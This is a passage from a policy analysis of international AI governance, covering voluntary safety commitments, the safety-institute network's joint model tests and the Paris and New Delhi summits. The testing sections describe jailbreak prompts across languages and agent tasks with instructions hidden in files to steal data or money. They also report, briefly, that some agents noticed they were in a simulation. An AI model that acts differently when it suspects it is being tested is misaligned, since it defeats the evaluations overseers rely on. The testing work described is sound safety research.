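Supporters of voluntary commitments can cite these laws as evidence that promises make later regulation easier. A dozen companies had already written safety frameworks by the time legislators in California and the drafters of the EU's Code wanted them, so it was difficult to argue that the idea was impractical. The laws then influenced the companies' frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute observes that leading developers published fuller ones as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

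Seoul deserves less credit than this suggests. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act five months before the summit, and the first company frameworks were older still. The summit made frameworks normal among a larger group of companies, which helped determine what the rules required, but it does not explain why Europe or California decided to have rules.

Critics think that voluntary promises give governments an excuse to wait. On the day of the announcement, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned that companies could benefit from the reputation a safety promise brings without keeping the promise. By July 2026, the voluntary system was eroding before governments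 had put a durable alternative in place, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Britain is the critics' strongest example, because it still had no compulsory testing more than two years after it co-hosted the summit. But its ministers were reluctant to regulate well before Seoul, so the commitments may have made it easier to wait without causing the delay. South Korea relied on the same promises, but its parliament still passed an AI law in December 2024, a revised version of a draft that had stalled before the summit.

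## The international network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders meeting by video agreed to link their AI safety institutes. That November, ten government bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco as a standing organisation. They came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya got a seat although it had not been in the leaders' session. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Seoul text but got no seats of their own.

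In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and no member offered the others access to a model.

The members' most concrete work has been three joint tests, the first of which they ran just before the launch. They ran each one mainly to learn how to test, so the results are better evidence about methods than about which models are safe.

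### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes tests that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for download, on three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions).

On a benchmark of school arithmetic, Singapore's team at first measured 89.9 percent correct answers and the American team 96.4 percent. The teams compared their code and found that their programs read the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 percent. On a reading test designed to show whether the model invents answers, scores ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States, largely because the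 American team had put more work into its instructions to the model. If a law ever depends on such a score, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another.

The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the institute gave the model worked examples only in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help them design a fairer test.

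### Ten languages

The network's second exercise, published in February 2025 as the Paris summit opened, relied on native speakers. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

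One model gave acceptable answers 85 percent of the time on average and the other 74 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks safely. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, an unusually wide gap.

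The human checkers disagreed with the automated grader in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. Typically, a model began with a warning but still gave harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found problems that a distant developer could easily miss. Translation software kept producing Mandarin instead. A prompt meant to test respect for copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

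Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this part used more than 130,000 prompts to test Mistral Large, drawn from a public benchmark and one that France had developed internally. Japan and South Korea translated the benchmarks. This time the institutes agreed in advance on their instructions to the model, so they needed much less checking than in the first exercise.

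### Agents, fraud and leaks

The third exercise, on AI agents, came out in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Two agents, which the network did not name, each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, including Hindi, which the second exercise had left out. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or banking software.

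In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as obtaining another person's chat history. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was ambiguous, for instance because two contacts had the same name, and a careful agent would ask for clarification.

The better agent passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed between 14 and 35 percent. In some categories of the earlier chatbot test, models had passed about 99 percent. This comparison makes the agents look less safe than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour is a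 poorer guide to what they would do outside one.

Automated judges did worse than before. They disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient.

In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, the British, Australian and EU bodies tested two open models. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed. A government that overlooked such faults could underestimate what a model can do.

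*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search for a later joint exercise had found none by October 2026. The network has therefore not published a joint test of any model released in the past year, during which agents have become far more capable.

### A new name and a first guide

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The new name omits the word "safety", as the trade publication MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

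American politics is the most likely reason the network dropped "safety" from its name. In June 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), it also gave the institute a mission that put more weight on national security, innovation and competitiveness. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. The network's new name made it easier for the United States to stay, and also fairly described its joint tests, which had mostly been about methods.

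The network's tone changed along with its name. In 2024 the members wrote about minimising harm and including more countries. The 2025 announcement was about trust, adoption and jobs, and did not mention new members. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that, after San Diego, the members listed as an open question whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model's abilities could cause harm. This is a basic point for a body that began with safety to leave unsettled. The members agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, which was the clearest lesson of the joint tests.

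The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, written for outside organisations that test models. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore, Canada and France each wrote an accompanying paper. Canada's paper argues that evaluators should publish their methods but hold back details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

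### What each member can do

Budgets are hard to compare because the members are different kinds of organization. The EU's AI Office regulates AI as well as testing it, and Australia borrowed researchers from its national science agency for the joint tests. The names on the two full reports give a rough idea of how many specialists each member could spare. The table uses counts by Adan and colleagues, who estimated them from the order of the names.

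| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | People credited, February 2025 | People credited, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | Did not take part |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| EU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
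| Canada | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Singapore, a city-state with no frontier developer, stands out because it led part of every exercise, ran most of the language tests on its own software and wrote the instructions that the other members used to grade answers. Britain has a similar record and also has early access to several developers' models. Japan co-led the second exercise and ran its own tests in Japanese, but in the third it only translated, checked and analysed.

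Kenya credited the same four people in the second and third exercises. In the second, they checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which put risks they had chosen into an international test. But Singapore ran those tasks and set the rules for scoring them. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing power.

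Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", in which a country can supply languages and ideas but cannot decide what to test or repeat the test later. Canada complicates the argument because it is rich and hosted the Vancouver meeting, yet there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises either. They acknowledge that both countries may have chosen their roles, and that the published reports may leave out some of what the countries did.

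Members differ less in their legal powers than in their technical ones, because hardly any have legal powers. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, since developers have legal duties under the AI Act.

### Dependence on companies and on Washington

The network ran most of its tests on downloadable models, so it rarely needed a developer's permission. Using these models also made the tests easy to share and repeat, but many of the most capable models cannot be downloaded. Each institute has to reach its own arrangement with the developer to examine one of those before release.

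Wählisch writes that an institute's independence is limited because officials who criticise a developer too strongly may lose access to its next model. The developer can mention government testing in its publicity without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was good enough. An institute that finds a serious danger usually can't make the company delay a release or improve its safeguards.

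Membership in the network does not give a government the right to access models built in another member country. Anthropic withheld new models from Britain's institute in September 2026, when Britain was the network's coordinator and the United States, where Anthropic is based, was also a member.

American participation in the joint tests fell quickly after the change of government in January 2025. The United States had hosted the network's launch and co-led the first exercise. In the second, it only commented on the cybersecurity results, and it was the only member to miss the third, though its testers continued to assess models at home. The third exercise was still the largest so far, but the other members lost a regular chance to work alongside the government with the best access to frontier developers. The United States remains a member, and the 2026 guide builds on a document from its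 standards agency.

### Who is outside, and whether to let them in

The network has the same ten members as in 2024, despite its promise of inclusion. They cover 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 EU countries. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America. India has an institute but is not a member, although the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu. Germany decided in June 2026 to found an institute, which may seek to join.

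China's counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also outside the network, which therefore includes only one of the two leading states. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two countries began their own dialogue on AI in September 2026. The two governments can therefore discuss testing without the network's other nine members.

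The joint tests are the best argument for admitting more countries. In the exercise on agents, automated judges were weakest in Telugu and Hindi, for which the network had no Indian member to consult, and in Kiswahili, for which Kenya had to use Singapore's scoring rules. The network has not tried thousands of other languages, and some local forms of fraud are ones that nobody in London or Singapore would think to include.

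Supporters of a small group can point to the first exercise, in which three well-equipped institutes needed weekly meetings and shared code to agree on a score on a school arithmetic test. The same work would be much slower with fifty members. Some findings are also dangerous to circulate, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Admitting China would make this problem worse, because American officials would be reluctant to share such findings with it.

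The network's joint exercises have relied largely on public benchmarks and downloadable models, which India or Brazil could use without learning anyone's secrets. Secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees tests of unreleased models, but the network has not published any joint tests of that kind. A new member without computing power, however, would probably end up translating for the others. Adan and colleagues therefore want every participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one group of tasks and keep the right to reuse the tools it helped to build. Someone other than the poorest members would have to pay for this. The choice of whom to admit has also become more important since November 2026, when Finland, Norway, France and their partners gave the network a role in their proposals.

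## Paris 2025 and the refusal of the United States and the United Kingdom to sign

France hosted the third AI summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Britain had started the series at Bletchley Park with a summit limited to about 100 guests, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. Investors promised France more than €100 billion. Governments endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

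### Why "safety" became "action"

Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called this one the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* takes "action" to mean getting people and firms to use AI. President Macron wanted to talk about opportunity and attract investors. France could offer them some 600 AI start-ups and plenty of nuclear electricity. Macron told the summit that in France "we just 'plug baby, plug!'", a play on President Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

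The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the official aims as wide access to safe and reliable AI, less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. The organisers divided the programme into five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. Preparatory groups had been meeting since the summer of 2024, months before Trump's election, so France probably did not widen the agenda to please him.

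There was a good case for broadening the summit beyond safety. A country with no frontier developer and little computing power may care more about jobs, electricity and access to AI than about the thresholds in an American company's safety framework. At the summit, the UN Secretary-General warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", in a speech published by the United Nations. A month earlier, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues had written in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that a broader summit could bring in emerging AI powers such as India, but might dilute the work on safety that no other forum specialised in.

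### What the signatories agreed

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet is about two pages long and covers only civilian uses of AI. Its signatories set six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that it is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- encouraging innovation and avoiding market concentration;
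- using AI in ways that are good for workers and growth;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- coordinating international governance.

They attached three projects to these priorities. Nine founding countries had launched a platform to fund public-interest AI, the International Energy Agency (IEA) would run an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories would study AI's effects on jobs. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which UN members had agreed to start when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024.

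CSIS slightly overstates the change when it writes that the concept of safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents. In one paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise more work on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. But they only "note" the companies' voluntary commitments, and they do not mention biological weapons, loss of control or thresholds for severe risk, all of which ministers had discussed in Seoul nine months earlier.

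Leaders had little left to negotiate when they arrived. EU governments had unanimously approved the text on 6 February (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025), and the draft that EU officials circulated the next day is almost identical to the final version. One late change weakened the section on governance. A working group of 29 states, along with companies and other organisations, had spent seven months mapping where AI governance was needed, according to its co-chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). In the draft, governments had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). In the final text, they took note of discussions in other forums instead.

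### How many governments signed

The official list of signatories is in the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which the Élysée, the French president's office, issued on 11 February. It names 58 states, including the Vatican, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. The English copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has the same 60 names.

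Some counts are higher, probably because three countries signed late. The Élysée told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill), and by the next day it was counting 61, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). The official list doesn't name the three. Climate Action reached 63 by adding the EU and the African Union Commission to the 61. Some lists also include other organisations. One version of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries, among them the OECD and the software company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

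Four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the 11 February list of signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, says that several Bletchley countries besides the United States and Britain refused to sign, but he does not name them.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The US government did not immediately explain its decision. The best public evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he said that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. He also said that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and that American AI would not become a tool for censorship (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

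According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This is a more likely explanation for the refusal than fear of regulation, since the statement contains no rules for companies, and Macron and the European Commission's Ursula von der Leyen also used the summit to promise less red tape.

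According to RUSI, *The Times* reported during the summit that the United States had insisted on a text with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. If so, the hosts, France and India, refused two of the three demands, because the final statement refers to both the environment and the UN. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 7 February. The hosts kept the language that mattered to most of their guests, but the United States did not sign.

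Britain's explanation was more specific. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following the United States, and the government signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

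Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what in the text the British government disagreed with. But Britain was objecting to omissions, and it was right about them. The Bletchley Declaration had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as dangers, and the Paris statement named neither. Days later Britain put "security" into the name of its AI institute, which fits its stated reason for not signing. The wish to stay close to Washington may still have played a part. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

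Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said Britain's refusal to sign risked undercutting the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Britain refused partly because the text was vague, although the text it had asked other governments to endorse in 2023 was also vague.

### What China, India and African countries gained

China had not endorsed either of the government texts in Seoul, so its signature in Paris brought it back into the summit process. The text suited China. The signatories favoured open AI models that comply with each country's own framework, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful model for anyone to download. They also listed China's World AI Conference among the next milestones. China Daily (2025) began its report with the news that around 60 countries, "including China", had signed. The statement required no change in what Chinese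 developers did, so China could easily appear more cooperative than the United States.

India gained more than any other Global Majority country. It co-chaired the summit and the working group on governance, and the Élysée announced on the last day that India would host the next meeting. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "collective, global efforts to establish governance and standards". The emphasis on access and capacity was close to what India had promoted in the G20.

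Seven African states signed: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Only three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy, spoke of an urgent need to help developing countries build AI capacity, and looked forward to an AI summit in Kigali, Rwanda. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were also founding members of the public-interest platform. The statement promised African governments no money, so any practical gain depended on that platform.

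### What became of the money

The platform became Current AI, a foundation that pays for open data, tools and models. It started with $400 million from France, other governments, companies and philanthropies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years (Fortune, 2025). Google and Salesforce were among its main corporate backers.

Seventeen months later, total commitments were still only a little over $400 million, of which the French government had provided €100 million. According to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, Current AI had just awarded its first grants, worth $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants amounted to less than 1 percent of the money promised. The funded projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and tools for auditing AI systems. Current AI has also worked with the Indian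 government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection, and with nine other organisations on an open-source chatbot.

Ayah Bdeir, its chief executive, rejects size as the main measure of success. This is reasonable for a project on a small language, but less so for an organization that wants to be a public alternative to the big AI companies. Still, unlike most summit declarations, the organization has produced things people can use.

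France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI. UNEP says the coalition's purpose is dialogue and joint projects to reduce AI's environmental damage and use AI to help cut emissions. CSIS found no substantial environmental commitments in the summit's results. The IEA did, however, set a date of 10 April 2025 for its observatory.

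The largest sums had little to do with governance. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, including a large data-centre campus backed by Emirati money. Von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe, of which companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion.

In January 2026 the French Ministry for AI and Digital Affairs' *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) reported that officials had identified 63 suitable sites for data centres in France and that developers had secured 26 of them. Companies wanted 28.6 gigawatts of power in total, but only 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, was for projects with both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. These figures include projects from later investment events, and much work remains between securing a site and operating a data centre. The Emirati-funded campus, by then a €50 billion project, was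 still in public consultation that month, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale.

In the run-up to the G7 summit in June 2026, companies pledged another €93 billion to France, mostly from the Japanese firm SoftBank, which plans to spend up to €75 billion on data centres. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that much of Macron's plan depends on money and infrastructure he doesn't control. Hosting the computers also gives France no say over how an American company trains or tests its models.

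### Whether the change of theme was a mistake

The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Ó hÉigeartaigh is harsher, writing that the organisers "excised" risk rather than just giving it a lower priority, and that speakers told delegates from the opening address onwards to dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Present-day harms also got little attention, which weakens the defence that France had only shifted the focus from distant dangers to urgent ones.

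The official event did not cover the companies' safety frameworks. According to CSIS, companies used the stage to show new products instead. This was a loss, because eight of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments never published a framework. Asking them at the summit to explain why might have changed this with little effort.

Work on severe risks continued elsewhere, in the institutes' joint tests, Bengio's second full report and the new rules in the EU and California. France cannot take credit for any of this, but the critics were partly wrong to fear that progress depended on the summit series.

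The number of signatories rose from 28 states at Bletchley to 58 in Paris. This is the defenders' best evidence, but it overstates how many governments the new agenda attracted. Twenty-two of the 58 had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Mexico and New Zealand had joined in Seoul. Another 21 were members of the EU, which had signed at Bletchley. The remaining 13 were new: Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.

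None of the 13 countries had a nominee on the panel advising the 2026 safety report, and none has joined the international network of testing institutes. The broader agenda gave them a reason to come to Paris, but nobody used their presence to bring them into the work on frontier AI. Australia's government said the Paris statement "builds on" the Bletchley and Seoul declarations (Australian Department of Industry), but these countries had little to build on.

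Before the summit, Dennis and colleagues had proposed three tests for it. France passed the first, securing the future of the series, by naming India as the next host, although some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits. The result was mixed on the second, senior engagement from both leading states, because Vance and a Chinese vice premier came but only China signed. France failed the third, progress on earlier safety promises. It could have passed without American help by giving companies an hour on the main stage to present their frameworks, which required no signatures.

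Ó hÉigeartaigh instead concluded that future hosts should not try to put safety back into such a crowded agenda. He wanted a separate process limited to the most advanced models, which he thought the United States would find easier to support. Its retreat from the joint tests and the safety report showed that it was not ready to support one at first. In September 2026 it opened talks on AI with China, which were roughly the kind of narrow process he had in mind but did not include France, India or Britain. Two months later, France put the word "safety" back in a title with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

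## New Delhi 2026 and the plans for Geneva 2027

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier, hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series to be held in a Global Majority country. This time the United States and Britain endorsed the governments' declaration, along with China, Russia and 86 other countries.

### What India wanted

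The Indian government wanted other governments to talk less about who builds the most capable models and more about what people do with them. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, explains the government's reasoning that countries across the Global South share problems such as overstretched hospitals and uneven schooling, so a tool that works in one may well work in another. India had made a similar case as G20 host in 2023.

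India also wanted investment, and got promises of more than $200 billion (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, promised most of it, with Adani's share spread out to 2035.

Seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", prepared the summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, India chaired each group alongside co-chairs from other countries. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau said more than 100 countries had "engaged" through these groups, which could mean anything from writing a draft to joining a call.

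The summit was hundreds of times larger than the one in Paris. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 (Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026) to 600,000 (Singh and colleagues). The organisers had opened it to the public, and many of the visitors were young engineers. Twenty-two heads of state or government came, as did the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who said Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

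### Seven pillars

The New Delhi Declaration has one short passage for each working group, in which the governments made a general statement and then acknowledged one or more voluntary projects. The table summarises the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published.

| Pillar | What the governments said | Projects they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Every country needs affordable access to AI resources and good connectivity | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
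| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of AI, including open-source applications, can drive development | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and trusted AI | People will benefit more from AI if it is secure and they trust it | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure would help scientists use AI | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
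| Access for social empowerment | AI can help people get information, services and opportunities | A platform for sharing what has worked |
| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI needs more and more energy and natural resources, so efficiency matters | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

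The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long. The governments set no deadlines, promised no money and asked nothing specific of any company. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in New Delhi for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and computing power, but the declaration does not mention the fund.

The New Delhi text also omits the words "safety" and "risk". Singh and colleagues counted fifteen references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, fourteen in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. The signatories came closest to the subject when they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The working group on safety had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools for the Global South, and the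 Trusted AI Commons is apparently the same idea under another name.

As in Paris, leaders had almost nothing left to negotiate when they arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text.

### Why the United States, China and Britain all endorsed it

The New Delhi text avoids nearly everything that American officials had reportedly objected to in Paris. It mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and it treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency. India had a working group on inclusion, but the declaration calls this subject "access for social empowerment" and does not use the words "inclusive" or "diversity". This wording made the text much easier for the United States to accept, though India may not have chosen it for that reason.

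Brookings notes that the declaration is voluntary and non-binding. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI, and because the declaration bound no one, his government could endorse it without contradicting him. Kratsios also used the summit to promote an export programme that offers other countries "sovereign" AI built on American chips, cloud services and models.

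China had signed in Paris, and the New Delhi text was at least as easy for China to accept. The signatories favoured open-source AI "where appropriate", promised to respect national sovereignty and required nothing of Chinese developers.

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its complaint that the Paris statement was too vague, because the New Delhi Declaration is vaguer on governance and its short passage on security mentions no specific threat. The pillar's title does use "secure", which suits Britain's emphasis on security. But the bigger difference between the two summits was probably that the United States signed the second text, so Britain no longer had to choose between its closest ally and the other signatories.

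The number of endorsers grew after the summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks that total down into 86 countries and two organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The Indian foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Several accounts count the two organisations as states and so report 92 countries.

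The United States and Iran both endorsed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine. Twelve African countries endorsed it, compared with seven in Paris. Nigeria and South Africa had signed in Paris but did not endorse this text.

### The Charter, the Commons and the companies' promises

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for widening access to the basic resources of AI, supporting innovation that meets local needs and making countries' AI sectors more resilient. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues. The other signatories of the declaration took note of it, so more than two-thirds of the governments that praised affordable access to AI did not endorse the framework for providing it.

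The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have helped particular groups, such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry uses the same format to list the project's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether it would work in their own countries. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa. It needs few resources, and many African countries share India's common-law tradition.

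Carnegie India helped build the Commons, so its scholars are not neutral about it, but they are frank about its weaknesses. They say that checking new entries and keeping old ones up to date requires an institution and a budget. They also want it to include projects that failed or did harm. Officials could learn very little about a project's chances of success from a collection made up only of successes.

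Thirteen AI developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. They made two promises:

- to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
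- to improve how they test their systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

Unlike the fourth Seoul promise, neither of these could require a company to hold back a model. The promise on languages still matters for safety, because joint tests by the network of AI safety institutes found that safeguards were usually weaker outside English, and developers are best placed to fix this.

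### What has been delivered since February

There is little public evidence of delivery, though the Trusted AI Commons had entries by April. The OECD planned to contribute to it and to call for more open-source tools for the OECD's own catalogue, according to the *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026).

South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) explains that the companies were supposed to report their progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima framework. But when the OECD launched the new version of that framework in May, the organisations that had pledged to use it did not include Anthropic, Google or Meta. These companies can publish their findings elsewhere, but that would make the findings harder for governments to compare.

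India signed the guiding principles on efficient AI while companies were announcing enormous data centres there. Singh and colleagues expect these centres' water use to rise from about 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, with most of them in cities that are already short of water. As of April, India did not require a full environmental assessment before a company built a data centre, and its efficiency guidelines were only advisory. Indian officials could change both without anyone else's agreement, so whether they do is a fair test of how seriously India takes the summit it hosted.

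### Agenda-setting or trade fair

Singh and colleagues see the declaration as proof that a Global South country "can set the terms of a major multilateral technology conversation". They think later hosts will find it hard to drop the new priorities. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, agrees. It criticises earlier AI meetings for marginalising these countries' concerns and praises India for putting them at the centre.

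India picked the subjects, ran every working group and got both leading states and the whole G7 to endorse the result, which France had failed to do. But it won those endorsements with a text that required nothing of its signatories. India showed that a middle power can set a summit's agenda, but not that it can get a leading state to do something it would rather not do.

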